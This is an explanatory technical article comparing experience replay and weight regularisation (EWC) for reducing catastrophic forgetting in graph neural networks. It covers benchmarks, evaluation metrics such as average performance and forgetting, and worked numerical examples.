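# Catastrophic forgetting in graph neural networks: experience replay and weight regularisation compared

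## Graph neural networks, streams of tasks and how forgetting is measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which consist of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). It computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, and uses this representation to make predictions. Citation networks, social networks and road systems are all graphs, and many of them keep growing. New papers join a citation network every day, some in fields that did not exist when the classifier was trained. Retraining on all the data would keep the classifier up to date, but Yuan, Guan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Continual Graph Learning* that computing demands, storage limits and privacy often rule this out. Training only on the new data takes less computation, but it causes catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on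 earlier tasks.

The two main remedies for catastrophic forgetting are experience replay and weight regularisation. Experience replay keeps a small store of past data, called the buffer, and trains on it together with the new data. Weight regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks; elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known version. Which works better on graphs depends a good deal on how the experimenters set up the tasks and which metric they report, so both need to be defined before any results are discussed.

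### Message passing

Most work on forgetting in GNNs concerns node classification, in which a model predicts the labels of nodes in a graph. The usual small example is Cora, a graph whose nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and whose edges are the 5,429 citations between them. A paper's features are 1,433 numbers recording which words occur in it, and its label is one of seven subject classes. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model on the features and links of all the papers but the labels of only 20 per class, then tested it on 1,000 others.

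GNNs solve it by message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gives a form general enough to cover at least eight earlier models. For each node $v$, a layer computes a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and combines the sum with the representation $v$ already has:

$$m_v^{(l+1)} = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_l\left(h_v^{(l)}, h_u^{(l)}, e_{vu}\right), \qquad h_v^{(l+1)} = U_l\left(h_v^{(l)}, m_v^{(l+1)}\right)$$

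Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $v$ at layer $l$ (at layer 0, its raw features), $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{vu}$ holds any features of the edge between $v$ and $u$. Training adjusts the weights inside the functions $M_l$ and $U_l$.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the plainest common case. Written for a single node, its layer is

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\, h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

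where $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$ plus one for $v$ itself, $W^{(l)}$ is the layer's weight matrix and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The square root stops heavily cited papers from swamping the sum. With two layers, each prediction draws on nodes up to two steps away.

Two variants come up often in the continual learning literature. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the GAT, which replaces the fixed factor with one that the network learns, so that some neighbours count for more than others. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SGC, which drops the nonlinearities between layers and merges the weight matrices into one, leaving a fixed smoothing over the neighbourhood followed by a linear classifier.

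All three apply the same weights $W$ to every node in the graph. When training on new papers changes $W$, the representations of the old papers change too. A new edge into an old paper's neighbourhood also changes that paper's representation.

### Turning a citation network into a stream of tasks

Studying forgetting requires a sequence of tasks, and most benchmarks create one from a complete graph. *CGLB* (Zhang, Song and Tao, 2022) does this with CoraFull, a larger relative of Cora that has 19,793 papers in 70 classes. It divides the classes into 35 pairs, in the order in which the dataset lists them, and each pair, with its papers, is one task. The model trains on the labelled papers of task 1, then on those of task 2 without the labels of task 1, and so on to task 35. After each task, it is tested on every task so far. The same method gives 20 tasks on Arxiv (169,343 papers), 20 on Reddit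 and 23 on Products, a network of about 2.4 million goods that people buy together.

Splitting the classes into pairs gives the longest stream, because each task needs at least two classes. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs because more tasks mean more severe forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Graph Neural Networks with Experience Replay* (Zhou and Cao, 2021), which brought replay to GNNs, had split Cora into only three tasks of two classes. A forgetting score over three tasks is hardly comparable to one over 35, even if both have the same name.

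The construction is artificial, and Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) object to one part of it in *BeGin*. In *CGLB*, an edge arrives when the classes of its endpoints arrive, so the graph grows only as new classes arrive, which is not how real citation networks grow. For node classification, their own benchmark includes the whole graph from the start and changes only which nodes carry labels, except in the setting where time defines the tasks. This is cleaner in one respect, but the neighbourhood of an old node then never changes, so the experiment omits one of the difficulties peculiar to graphs.

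### What the model knows at test time

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the first task contains physics and chemistry papers, and the second contains biology and mathematics papers. After training on both tasks, the model receives a physics paper.

In the task-incremental setting, a paper to be classified comes with a tag indicating task 1, and the model chooses between physics and chemistry. It can keep a separate output layer for each task and never has to tell physics from biology. In the class-incremental setting there is no tag, and the model must choose among all four subjects. On CoraFull, the model chooses between two classes in the first setting and among 70 in the second. Older papers call these "multi-head" and "single-head" evaluation. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) argues for the harder single-head evaluation because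 the tag gives away much of the answer, and would give away all of it if a task had only one class.

Classifying without tags is hard partly because the model never trains on physics and biology side by side, so nothing in its training separates the two. *TAAM* (2026) treats this "inter-task class separation" as a separate problem from forgetting. Some recent methods avoid this problem by inferring the missing tag. In *CoPE-CGL*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) withhold the tag but, following earlier work, assume by default that all the nodes in a test graph come from one task. A method can then identify the task by a vote across the nodes and choose only among that task's classes. This still counts as class-incremental in current usage, but it is much easier than classifying a single paper from an unknown field. Lim and colleagues note the difference and also test graphs that mix tasks.

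The domain-incremental setting keeps the classes fixed and changes the kind of input. Ko and colleagues use a network of users of the streaming site Twitch, where the model predicts whether a user joins the affiliate programme and each of the 21 tasks covers a different broadcasting language. Sources disagree about whether the model is given the task tag. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), which set out the task-, domain- and class-incremental scenarios for neural networks in general, defines the setting without it, while Yuan and colleagues describe it as available. The tag matters less than in the other settings, because the possible answers are the same with or without it.

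Ko and colleagues add a time-incremental setting, in which each task covers a period of time. On the Arxiv network, the first task contains papers up to 1997 and each later task covers the next year, for 24 tasks in total. The graph itself grows from task to task, and new classes may appear.

### Inter-task edges

An inter-task edge joins nodes from different tasks, for instance a mathematics paper in task 2 and a physics paper in task 1 that it cites. Continual learning on graphs needs a rule for handling these edges, which have no equivalent in image data.

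If old data are strictly off limits, the edges between old and new tasks must be removed, because message passing would carry the features of an old physics paper into the representation of a new mathematics paper. Zhang and colleagues consider it more practical to keep the edges and forbid only the old labels, but they tested both settings. Keeping the edges changes the neighbourhoods of old nodes after training on those nodes has ended (a structural shift), but it also leaks information about old tasks into the training on new ones, which may reduce forgetting. The net effect varied with the dataset and the method.

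Lim and colleagues call class-incremental learning "transductive" without inter-task edges and "inductive" with them. In their inductive version, old nodes and old classes may also reappear in later tasks, a case that Zhang and colleagues left out as too easy. Both words already had other meanings in ordinary graph learning. As Yuan and colleagues use them, transductive means that the test nodes are in the same graph as the training nodes, and inductive means that they may belong to a graph the model was never given. The terms "with inter-task edges" and "without inter-task edges" avoid the confusion.

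### Stability, plasticity and the two reference points

Continual learning has two conflicting aims: stability, which is keeping what the model learned before, and plasticity, which is the ability to learn something new. Freezing a network's weights makes it perfectly stable but prevents it from learning. If the network instead trains freely on each new task, it is as plastic as it can be but forgets earlier ones.

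That second network, which papers call fine-tuning or the bare model, is the usual lower reference point. It is the same GNN trained on the tasks in turn with no protection against forgetting. The upper reference point is joint training, where the GNN trains on all the tasks at once and so has no earlier tasks to forget. *DRIFT* (2026), a benchmark for streams without clear task boundaries, still uses both reference points.

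The scores of both references, joint training and the bare model, depend on the setting, and a method's score means little without them. On CoraFull without inter-task edges, Zhang and colleagues found that joint training averaged 95.2% when the model had the task tag and 80.6% when it did not. This gap arises because choosing among 70 classes is harder than choosing between two, not because of forgetting. The bare model averaged 58.0% with the tag and 2.9% without. Guessing between two classes gives about 50%, so 58.0% is only about 8 points above chance. The 2.9% is almost exactly what a model would score if it classified the last task perfectly and got every paper from the other 34 tasks wrong, since 100/35 is about 2.9.

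Zhang and colleagues call the two references bounds, which is slightly too strong because some results fall outside them. On Products with inter-task edges, the replay method of Zhou and Cao averaged 88.9%, against 87.6% for joint training. Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs, scored 56.1% on CoraFull with the tag, below the bare model.

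### The performance matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the model on every task after each stage of training and writing the results in a matrix. The entry $M_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$. Here is an invented run with three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | | |
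| After training on task 2 | 60 | 92 | |
| After training on task 3 | 40 | 70 | 94 |

Reading down a column shows the model forgetting a task. The diagonal shows how well it learned each task in the first place. Two summary numbers have become standard, average performance (AP) and average forgetting (AF):

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} M_{T,j}, \qquad \mathrm{AF} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(M_{T,j} - M_{j,j}\right)$$

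AP is the mean of the bottom row, (40 + 70 + 94)/3 = 68. AF is the mean difference between the bottom row and the diagonal for every task except the last, which is left out because no training follows it. The differences are 40 − 90 = −50 and 70 − 92 = −22, so AF is −36. A negative AF means forgetting, while a positive AF means that later training improved performance on the earlier tasks, which can happen.

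A third number, the mean of the diagonal, is often mistaken for final accuracy. Here it is (90 + 92 + 94)/3 = 92. It averages the accuracy on each task measured just after the model learns that task, before later tasks can reduce it. Zhou and Cao call this the "performance mean". In their results, a plain GAT on Cora, with no protection against forgetting, has a performance mean of 94.19% and 30.84 points of forgetting. A reader who takes the 94.19% for final accuracy will conclude that forgetting was not a problem.

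The three numbers are tied together. Each final accuracy is the accuracy just after learning plus the change since, so averaging over tasks gives

$$\mathrm{AP} = \mathrm{PM} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\mathrm{AF}$$

where PM is the performance mean. In the invented run, 92 − (2/3) × 36 = 68. In effect PM measures plasticity, AF measures stability, and AP puts them together. The same sum places the GAT's final accuracy on Cora at about 74%. This is only an estimate, because Zhou and Cao count three forgetting values for three tasks, which suggests that they average over every pair of an earlier and a later task and not just over the bottom row. In the invented run that would give 34 points of forgetting instead of 36.

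Recent papers still differ in which metrics they use and what they call them. *CA-DGCL* (2026) reports a performance mean and a forgetting measure adapted to dynamic graphs. *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the mean of the diagonal "average plasticity" and abbreviates it to AP, which most of the field uses for the mean of the bottom row. *UFO* (2026) uses the standard formulas but calls them "accuracy" and "forgetting".

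The sign of AF also varies between papers. Ko and colleagues print it as a positive drop, so 36 in place of −36. *DRIFT* also prints a positive drop but measures it from the model's best accuracy on the task, a variant that goes back to Chaudhry and colleagues. In their example, accuracy on a task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages of training, so the drop is 0.2 from the first value and 0.3 from the peak. The two versions agree whenever accuracy on a task only falls, as in the invented run.

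### Why AF is not enough on its own

A model can forget little because it learned little. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues on classifying molecules, with 15 tasks and no task tag, is a clear example. LwF had an AF of −16.1 against −66.3 for the bare model, but their APs were almost the same, at 5.7 and 5.4, while joint training reached 77.2. By the formula above, the bare model averaged about 67% on each task just after learning it and LwF about 21%, so LwF had much less to forget.

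Chaudhry and colleagues call this failure to learn new tasks intransigence. They measure it as the accuracy of a reference model with access to all the data so far, minus the continual learner's accuracy just after it finishes the task. If the reference scored 95 on every task of the invented run, mean intransigence would be 95 − 92 = 3 points. They expect intransigence to be a problem for weight regularisation in particular, because a strong penalty on changing old weights reduces forgetting but raises intransigence, and a weak one does the reverse. Increasing the penalty can therefore make a regularisation method look as good as one likes on AF alone.

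Replay can also produce odd values. On Arxiv, with task tags and without inter-task edges, Zhang and colleagues measured an AF of +11.4 for Zhou and Cao's method, meaning that later training improved the model on its old tasks, though from a low start. Since its AP was 86.7, the model must have averaged about 76% just after learning each task, compared with roughly 88% for the bare model. Its final AP was still far above the bare model's 61.7 and a little below the 90.3 of joint training.

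## How experience replay works on a graph

Zhou and Cao's replay method, ER-GNN, applies an approach to graphs that had already worked for images. A node is harder to store than an image because a GNN also needs the node's neighbours to classify it, while an image contains everything a network needs. Most later replay methods therefore change what the buffer holds.

### The training loop of ER-GNN

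ER-GNN begins with random weights and an empty buffer. For each task it then goes through four steps:

1. Collect the task's labelled training nodes, $D$, and the stored nodes, $B$.
2. Compute the classification loss on each set and combine the two in a weighted sum.
3. Train the network to minimise that sum.
4. Choose $e$ training nodes from each class of the task and add them to the buffer.

Nodes stay in the buffer once added. Zhou and Cao set $e = 1$ except when studying the effect of $e$. With Cora split into three tasks of two classes each, the buffer is therefore empty during task 1, holds two nodes during task 2 and holds four during task 3. The loop works with any GNN. They ran it mainly with GAT, and also with SGC and the graph isomorphism network (GIN).

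The weighted sum is

$$L' = \beta\, L(D) + (1-\beta)\, L(B), \qquad \beta = \frac{|B|}{|D| + |B|}$$

The weight $\beta$ multiplies the loss on the new nodes but grows with the number of stored ones. This keeps the larger set from dominating $L$, which is a sum over nodes. Cora has 20 labelled nodes per class, so during task 2 the network trains on 40 new nodes and 2 stored ones, and $\beta = 2/42 \approx 0.048$. Each new node has weight 0.048 and each stored node has weight 0.952, which is 20 times as much. The 40 new nodes have a total weight of $40 \times 0.048 \approx 1.9$, and so do the 2 stored ones. The two totals are equal for any set sizes, because $\beta|D|$ and $(1-\beta)|B|$ both equal $|D||B|/(|D|+|B|)$.

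The new task always gets half of the total weight, and the old tasks share the other half. During task 3 on Cora, tasks 1 and 2 get a quarter each. With the same number of stored nodes per task, each of the 34 earlier tasks would get about 1.5% during the last task on CoraFull.

During the first task the buffer is empty, so $\beta = 0$ and the formula gives a loss of zero, which means that task has to use the ordinary loss. The balance between stored and new nodes depends on $L$ being a sum. If the code averages over nodes instead, as many library functions do by default, each stored node in the Cora example counts 400 times as much as a new one, and the buffer as a whole outweighs the new data by 20 to 1. In *DSLR*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) average each part and treat $\beta$ as a hyperparameter.

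### Choosing which nodes to store

With one stored node per class, a lot depends on which node it is. Zhou and Cao propose three selection rules.

The mean of feature method, borrowed from work on image classification, averages the feature vectors of the nodes in a class and stores the $e$ nodes closest to the average. It can average either the raw features or the embeddings that the GNN computes from them. In both cases the buffer keeps the raw features, because the network has to process the stored nodes again with its current weights.

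Coverage maximisation counts, for each node, how many nodes from other classes of the same task lie within a fixed distance $d$, and stores the $e$ nodes with the lowest counts. A physics paper with no chemistry papers near it would be chosen over one with a dozen. The aim was to spread the stored nodes evenly over the feature space, but the rule does not really do this, because it only measures how far a node is from other classes and can choose several nodes that are close together.

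Influence maximisation looks for the training nodes that matter most to the trained model. The direct way to measure this would be to delete a node, retrain, and see what changes, which means one retraining run per node. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, give an estimate without retraining. For a training node $v$ and a test node $u$,

$$I(v, u) = -\nabla_\theta L(u)^{\top}\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(v)$$

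Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, $\nabla_\theta L(v)$ is the gradient of the loss on $v$, and $H_\theta$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product $-H_\theta^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(v)$ estimates how the trained weights would move if $v$ counted slightly more in training. Multiplying it by $\nabla_\theta L(u)$ estimates the resulting change in the loss on $u$. Zhou and Cao sum this change over all test nodes and store the $e$ nodes of each class with the largest influence. Because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, inverting it is impractical, so they use the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the Hessian with a vector.

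With the minus sign in the formula, a node whose presence lowers the test loss gets a negative score, so the rule's "largest" must mean largest in magnitude or largest after flipping the sign. A more serious problem is that computing the loss on a test node requires its label, so the rule, taken literally, chooses the buffer using the labels on which the model is later scored. Computing the loss on a separate validation set would avoid this leak.

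### What a stored node loses

ER-GNN stores a node's features and label but not its edges. When the old graph is no longer available, the network has to process the stored node alone.

Suppose a paper in a GCN layer has nine neighbours, each of which also has nine. Every factor $1/\sqrt{d_v d_u}$ is then 1/10, so the paper's own features make up a tenth of the sum and the neighbours' features make up the rest. On replay the neighbours are missing, so $d_v$ is 1 and the paper's own features make up the whole sum. The GCN then works as an ordinary network that classifies each paper by its words alone. At test time the old papers have their citations again, so replay has trained the weights on a different kind of input from the one they are tested on.

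Storing the neighbours as well takes too much memory. A two-layer GNN also needs the neighbours' neighbours, and in general an $L$-layer GNN needs on the order of $d^L$ nodes for each stored node, where $d$ is the average number of neighbours. Zhang, Song and Tao (2022), in *Sparsified Subgraph Memory for Continual Graph Representation Learning*, call this "memory explosion" and give Reddit as an example. Its nodes have 492 neighbours on average and up to 21,657. For a two-layer GNN, the estimate is $492^2$, or about 242,000 nodes for each stored node, which is more than the roughly 233,000 nodes in the whole graph. The true number is lower because neighbourhoods overlap, but storing them whole is still impractical.

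### Storing a thinned neighbourhood

Zhang, Song and Tao's own solution, sparsified subgraph memory (SSM), stores a small sample of the neighbourhood. Picking nodes at random from the whole neighbourhood could leave some disconnected from the stored node, so their messages would never reach it. SSM therefore samples outwards, one hop at a time. For a two-layer GNN, it picks $k_1$ neighbours of the stored node, then $k_2$ nodes from among their neighbours, and keeps the edges that lead from one hop to the next. It can sample uniformly or according to how many edges each node has.

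The size of the stored subgraph depends only on $k_1 + k_2$, however dense the graph is. On replay, the network runs its usual message passing over this subgraph, so SSM works with any GNN. The stored node keeps only part of its original neighbourhood. With $k_1 = 10$, an average Reddit node would keep about 2% of its direct neighbours.

SSM also replaces ER-GNN's $\beta$ with a weight for each class, because class sizes in graph datasets differ enormously. In Products, the largest class has 668,950 nodes and the smallest has one. Zhang and colleagues intend the weights to even out the classes' contributions to the loss. Their printed formula makes each weight proportional to the size of its class, which would do the opposite, so they presumably meant the inverse.

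A successor, subgraph episodic memory (SEM), chooses edges more carefully, ranking them by their Ricci curvature. Much of the SSM paper also uses the name SEM, but for its own method. Ricci curvature measures how smoothly information flows along an edge, and it rises with the number of triangles and four-node cycles containing the edge. An edge that is the only link between two parts of a graph scores low. Computing the curvature of every edge is slow, so SEM samples edges with random walks that approximate the ranking, as Zhang, Song and Tao (2024) explain in their survey *Continual Learning on Graphs*.

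### Storing the neighbourhood as one vector

Replaying a node in a GNN requires its whole neighbourhood because the network applies weights between rounds of message passing. In a two-layer GCN, the first weight matrix transforms the neighbours' features before the second round of summing. Whenever that matrix changes, the network must recompute the intermediate representation of every neighbour.

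Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Topology-aware Embedding Memory for Continual Learning on Expanding Networks*, avoid this by separating the two operations. Their parameter-decoupled GNN (PDGNN) first combines the neighbourhood of node $v$ into a single vector, using a fixed function with nothing to train:

$$e_v = \sum_{w} \pi(v, w)\, x_w$$

Here $x_w$ is the feature vector of node $w$, and $\pi(v,w)$ is a fixed number that depends only on the structure of the graph. An ordinary neural network, which contains all the trainable weights, then classifies $e_v$. Since training never changes $e_v$, the buffer can store it in place of the neighbourhood, and replaying it changes the weights exactly as replaying the full neighbourhood would. A buffer of $n$ nodes holds $n$ vectors instead of on the order of $n d^L$.

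The simplest choice of $\pi$ repeats the GCN's neighbourhood averaging $L$ times with no weights in between, as SGC does. Another averages the results over different numbers of hops, and a third is based on PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. $\pi$ can also be nonlinear, as long as its weights are random and never trained.

Replaying one vector affects more than one node. If the classifier is linear, its score for $e_v$ is the weighted sum of its scores for the features of all the neighbours. Raising the score for "physics" on $e_v$ therefore also raises it on the neighbours' features, as though the network had trained on each with the label "physics". Zhang and colleagues call this the pseudo-training effect and prove a version of it for nonlinear classifiers too. It helps when neighbours tend to share a class and does harm otherwise. In Products, 81% of edges join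 nodes of the same class, compared with only 57% in CoraFull, so much of the pseudo-training on CoraFull uses the wrong label.

The effect suggests storing nodes with large neighbourhoods. PDGNN samples nodes with probability proportional to the number of nodes in their neighbourhood. This rule is called "coverage maximisation". ER-GNN's rule has the same name but is very different, as it counts nearby nodes of other classes in the feature space.

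PDGNN's compact buffer works only with decoupled networks of this kind, whereas SSM works with any GNN. PDGNN therefore can't use GAT, which learns its neighbour weights. The stored vector $e_v$ also stays fixed as the graph changes, so if a new paper cites a stored paper a year later, $e_v$ still describes the old neighbourhood.

### Storing a synthetic graph

In *PUMA*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) compress each task's graph into a small set of synthetic nodes and store no real ones. PUMA extends their earlier method, Condense and Train (CaT), which also compresses graphs this way. At their default buffer size, a task shrinks to 30 nodes on Arxiv and two on CoraFull.

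Condensation starts by giving the synthetic nodes class labels in the same proportions as in the real graph, and features copied from randomly chosen real nodes. It then runs both graphs through a GNN with random, untrained weights and compares the average embedding of each class:

$$\ell = \sum_{c} \frac{|E_c|}{|E|}\, \left\lVert \mathrm{mean}(E_c) - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde{E}_c) \right\rVert^2$$

where $E_c$ holds the embeddings of the real nodes in class $c$, $\tilde{E}_c$ holds those of the synthetic ones, and $|E_c|/|E|$ is the class's share of the nodes. Gradient descent then adjusts the features of the synthetic nodes, leaving the network alone, to make $\ell$ smaller. The procedure repeats with fresh random weights many times, so that the synthetic graph does not end up matching the real one under only one particular network.

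In PUMA the synthetic nodes have no edges, but the real nodes they imitate do, so the synthetic features move towards values that already include the neighbours' contribution. This makes them similar to the vectors in PDGNN's buffer, except that each one represents part of a class rather than a particular node. The random network must be nonlinear for the synthetic nodes to carry much information. If it were linear, a single synthetic node at the class average would reduce $\ell$ to zero, and the method would only store class means.

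CaT also trains differently from ER-GNN. ER-GNN trains on all the new data plus a few stored nodes and corrects the imbalance with $\beta$. CaT condenses the new task first and then trains only on the memory, in which every task is about equally large. On Arxiv, the last of the 20 tasks therefore gets a twentieth of the training weight, whereas ER-GNN would give it half. But because the network trains on the new task only in condensed form, any information lost in condensation is missing from the start.

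Liu and colleagues found three weaknesses in CaT, and PUMA addresses each of them.

- **Unlabelled nodes.** CaT matches only the labelled nodes. PUMA condenses the graph once, trains a classifier on the result together with the older memory, and uses it to guess the labels of the remaining nodes (test nodes included, though without their true labels). It keeps the confident guesses and condenses the graph again with the larger set.
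- **Old tasks crowding out new ones.** CaT carries its weights over from task to task, and the network trains on the early condensed graphs again and again. It fits them well and lags behind on the newest. PUMA resets the weights before each task and trains from scratch on the whole memory.
- **Speed.** CaT recomputes the message passing on the real graph for every random network. PUMA does it once per task and reuses the result. It also trains a plain network on the edge-free memory and then puts the trained weights into a GNN to make predictions on the real graph.

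Because PUMA resets the weights, only the memory carries over between tasks, and training on a new task cannot overwrite old knowledge in the weights. PUMA in effect does joint training on a tiny synthetic dataset. It can still lose accuracy on old tasks, because the network has more classes to tell apart and the condensed graphs omit some information.

### Diverse nodes with repaired neighbourhoods

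DSLR, from Choi and colleagues, assumes that the old graph stays available. The graph grows from task to task, and a stored node takes part in message passing with its neighbours in the current graph. The buffer therefore mainly determines which old nodes the model still trains on, so it matters whether those nodes and their neighbours are good examples.

Choi and colleagues plotted the nodes that the mean-of-feature method selects on Citeseer, another citation network, and found them clustered around the centre of each class. A larger buffer does not help much, since the next-closest node to the centre is usually similar to the one already stored. A network that replays only these nodes may forget the parts of the class far from the centre.

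DSLR instead defines the coverage of a node as all the nodes of its own class within a certain distance in the embedding space. The distance is a tunable multiple of the average distance between nodes in the class. DSLR aims to choose the set of nodes that together cover as much of the class as possible. Finding the best set is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general), so DSLR builds the set greedily. Neighbouring nodes cover mostly the same nodes, so this rule favours choices that are spread out, unlike ER-GNN's coverage rule. DMSG, another replay method and one of the baselines in *DRIFT*, considers diversity between classes as well as within them.

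Storing a more diverse set of nodes brings in more nodes from near the edge of a class, which tend to have neighbours from other classes. Message passing then mixes misleading information from these neighbours into the few examples that the network relies on to remember the class. In one Citeseer class, the stored nodes' average share of same-class neighbours fell from 0.68 under mean of feature to 0.57 under the coverage rule, though in another class it barely changed.

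DSLR also edits the edges of the stored nodes. It trains a second GNN to score how well two nodes belong together, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the loss trains this GNN to predict which edges exist, and the rest trains it to classify nodes correctly, so a high score means that two nodes have both a similar position in the graph and a similar class. DSLR then connects each stored node to the $N$ highest-scoring candidates and deletes its existing edges that score below a threshold. The candidates are the nodes that were closest to the stored node in the embedding space at the end of the previous task. Scoring only these saves time and keeps DSLR from linking a stored node to nodes from the current task. Choi and colleagues also tried adding edges just to raise the share of same-class neighbours, but this worked less well than their learned scores.

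When new edges arrive, the buffer can also stop representing the old nodes accurately, which is the structural shift described in the previous section. Structure-evolution-aware experience replay (SEA-ER), described in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, was designed to address this. It chooses which nodes to store so that every node of the old task is within a few steps of a stored one in the graph. It then reweights the stored nodes in the loss so that their representations in the new graph match, on average, the ones they had before the graph changed.

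### Using stored data to constrain the gradient

The methods so far all add the stored data to the training set in some form. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed for neural networks in general, instead uses the data to check each training step. They argue that ordinary replay, by repeatedly minimising the loss on a few stored examples, makes the network overfit to them, so GEM requires only that the loss on those examples does not rise.

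GEM keeps a separate store of examples for each past task, in the simplest version the last ones that arrived. At every training step it computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on the new data and a gradient $g_k$ of the loss on the store of each past task $k$. If the inner product $\langle g, g_k \rangle$ is negative, then a small step that improves the new task will make task $k$ worse. When this happens for any past task, GEM replaces $g$ with the closest vector $\tilde{g}$ that conflicts with none of them:

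$$\min_{\tilde{g}}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - \tilde{g} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \tilde{g}, g_k \rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } k < t$$

where $t$ is the current task. Take a network with two weights, where the new task gives $g = (1, -1)$ and task 1 gives $g_1 = (0, 1)$. The inner product is −1, so the step would hurt task 1. The closest vector without a conflict is $\tilde{g} = (1, 0)$. Training still moves the first weight, on which task 1 has no opinion, and leaves the second alone.

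Solving this problem directly would involve as many unknowns as the network has weights, so Lopez-Paz and Ranzato solve its dual, an equivalent problem with one unknown per past task. Most of the computation goes into calculating a gradient for every past task at every step, which means 34 extra gradients per step on the last task of CoraFull.

Averaged GEM (A-GEM) cuts this to one. It draws a random sample from all the stores together, computes a single reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$, and corrects $g$ only if it conflicts with that:

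$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\langle g_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

A-GEM protects old tasks less than GEM does, because one old task can get worse as long as the average does not. Suppose the example above has a second old task with $g_2 = (0, -2)$. The average of $g_1$ and $g_2$ is $(0, -0.5)$, which does not conflict with $g$, so A-GEM takes the step unchanged. Task 2 improves and task 1 gets worse. GEM would still have used $(1, 0)$ and left both tasks unchanged.

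GEM and A-GEM were not designed for graphs, and on graphs they have the same problem as ER-GNN. GEM's check is reliable only if the stored examples represent the old task well. If a node is stored without its neighbours, its gradient is computed on the wrong kind of input, so the check can allow a step that damages the old task or block one that would not. Both methods therefore need stored neighbourhoods, or some substitute for them, as ordinary replay does.

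## How weight regularisation works on a graph

Weight regularisation stores no old nodes, so it avoids the problem of missing neighbourhoods. After each task, it saves a copy of the weights and an importance score for each weight. The loss for the next task then includes a penalty for moving important weights away from their saved values. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the scores. Most were developed for image tasks and work on a GNN without changes, since a GNN's weights are ordinary matrices.

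### Deriving EWC

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that, because a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well, some setting that solves a new task B is probably close to the one that training found for the old task A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on B while penalising changes from the old weights, with stronger penalties on the weights that matter more to A.

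To find the right stiffness, they treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the data consist of two independent parts, $D_A$ and $D_B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. Task A contributes only through the middle term, the posterior distribution over the weights given task A's data.

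The exact posterior of a neural network is out of reach, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\theta^*_A$. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{const} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

$F_i$ is the precision of weight $i$, the inverse of its variance, and it is large if small changes to the weight do a lot of damage to task A. This form has one number per weight and ignores interactions between weights. Substituting it into Bayes' rule and changing the sign gives the EWC loss:

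$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Taken literally, the derivation sets $\lambda = 1$. In practice experimenters tune it to balance the old task against the new one.

For $F_i$, EWC uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x, \theta^*_A)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

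A weight's Fisher information is estimated by sampling a label $y$ for an old input $x$ from the trained network's predicted distribution, then squaring the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weight. The Fisher information equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum but needs only first derivatives. It is also never negative, so moving a weight away from its old value cannot lower the penalty.

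With more than two tasks, EWC can add a separate penalty for each old task or merge them into one, because a sum of quadratics is a quadratic. For a single weight, a penalty of strength 10 centred at 0 and another of strength 10 centred at 1 have the same effect as one penalty of strength 20 centred at 0.5.

### A network with two weights

Suppose that training on task A left both weights at 0, that the loss on task B is $(\theta_1 - 2)^2 + (\theta_2 - 2)^2$, and that $F = (10, 0.1)$ and $\lambda = 2$. EWC then minimises

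$$(\theta_1 - 2)^2 + (\theta_2 - 2)^2 + 10\,\theta_1^2 + 0.1\,\theta_2^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $\theta_i = 2/(1 + F_i)$, so $\theta_1 = 0.18$ and $\theta_2 = 1.82$. The important weight moves only 9% of the way to its new optimum, while the other moves 91%.

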